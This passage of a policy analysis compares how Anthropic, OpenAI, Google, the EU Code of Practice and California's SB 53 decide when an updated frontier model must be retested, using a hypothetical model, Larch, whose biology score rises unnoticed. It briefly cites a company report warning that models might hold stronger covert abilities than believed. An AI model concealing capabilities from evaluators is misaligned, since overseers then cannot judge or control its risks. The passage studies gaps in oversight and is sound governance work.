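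Claude Opus 5 was in a similar position. It was far better than Opus 4.8 at writing exploits, but Anthropic had already published its tests of Mythos 5, which was even better. The rule for analyses between reports would probably not have covered Opus 5, and cyberattack is not among the three risks it names. Anthropic tested the model anyway and published the results in a system card. Companies often do more than their policies require, but outsiders can hold them only to those requirements.

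The present rules replaced stricter-sounding ones that Anthropic had struggled to follow. Anthropic's history of the policy (2026) reproduces an October 2024 review of the first year under the original version. The company had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline because staff wanted to improve their elicitation, so it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering or taking the best of several attempts. In one field, the tests had not been designed to show the sixfold "scaling buffer" that the policy called for, and Anthropic said its methods could not yet predict such buffers with confidence.

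These admissions show why a fixed testing schedule is not enough by itself. A test run on schedule but without basic elicitation can give a worse answer than a later, more careful one. The lack of confident predictions also weakens the case for skipping a test because a model is forecast to remain safe.

Anthropic has meanwhile become less sure of its claims that its models lack dangerous abilities. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow and that models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes.

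### OpenAI's rule for incremental updates

In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI committed to evaluating every frontier model it planned to release externally. The framework covered incremental updates only if they brought an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. A significant change in how people could use an existing model, such as letting them fine-tune it or download its weights, could also require new work if it meant the old capabilities report no longer reasonably applied.

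The rule again applies whatever the subject of the update, but it depends on what the developer expected. If OpenAI trained a model on mathematics and its mathematics scores rose as planned, even a large gain would not be unexpected. A rise in biology scores would be unexpected, but the company would discover it only by testing biology. The rule therefore works best when staff already run automated tests in every dangerous field on each version. Otherwise, much depends on whether the company chooses to call the new version a frontier model or an incremental update.

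### European and American law

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Under its chapter on safety and security, a company must explain in a report on each model why it considers the risks acceptable. It must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been materially undermined.

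Google used almost the same words for its second condition in 2026. The European version is more demanding because the Code gives examples of what can undermine a justification, including material changes in capability through further post-training, new tools or more computation while the model is answering. Those examples cover both the May version of Larch and the Deep Think upgrade. A company that deliberately makes such a change must finish updating the report before it puts the changed model on the market.

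The Code also lets companies do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed in full. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant light benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company must also not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause harm, or know of any other difference that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk.

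This is the best of the written tests for a mathematics-only update. The exemption depends on measured scores, so a company cannot claim it just because the training data contained no biology. A benchmark relevant to biological weapons would have to include biology, so a rise in Larch's biology score would rule out the exemption. The protection would be weaker if the company chose benchmarks so easy or so hard that both versions would score about the same.

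California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires a large developer to publish a report, with summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The law requires disclosure but sets no independent standard for retesting, because each developer decides whether a modification is substantial enough and explains how it decides in its own published framework.

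California's SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with financial penalties if they don't, so a company's own conditions can become legal duties. But Anthropic states in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, so California can't necessarily enforce a promise made in the policy. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has followed California's approach closely since it was amended, and probably shares the weakness of letting developers set their own test for a substantial change.

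### Which rules would catch the update to Larch

The next table applies each rule to Larch's May update, supposing again that its biology score had risen to 64%, above the threshold.

| Rule | What calls for new tests or a new analysis | Would it catch the rise in biology? |
|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1 | A material gain that could undermine the case for accepting the risk | Yes, if staff run a biology test before deciding |
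| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A model significantly more capable than all those already analysed; otherwise a report every three to six months | At once if Larch is the company's strongest model and the gain counts as significant; otherwise months later, if the report contains new biology results |
| OpenAI, April 2025 edition | A new frontier model, or an update with an unexpectedly large gain | Yes, if the company calls it a new model; otherwise only if staff test biology anyway |
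| EU Code of Practice | A change that undermines the justification; fewer duties if scores on relevant benchmarks have not risen | Yes, if the biology benchmark can register the gain |
| California's SB 53 | A substantial modification, by the developer's own criteria | Only if the developer's own framework leads it to test biology |

These rules all work better when an update produces a large gain in mathematics, because the developer can see that something has changed. But if Larch had already scored 97% on the developer's mathematics tests in March, the general benchmarks would hardly move after the May training, even if that training improved its ability to work through long problems, including those in biology. Google's first condition would not be met, so Google would not need to consider the second. OpenAI would see an ordinary incremental update, and Anthropic would see no significant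 increase in capability. The European exemption would still be unavailable if the company's light benchmarks included a sufficiently difficult biology test.

The rules also differ in the consequences of a missed change. Google kept its safeguards against biological misuse in place for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, although neither model reached the alert threshold for biology. Those safeguards would still have applied if an update had raised either model's biology score unnoticed. A developer that had removed its safeguards because of an inability claim would not have had that protection.
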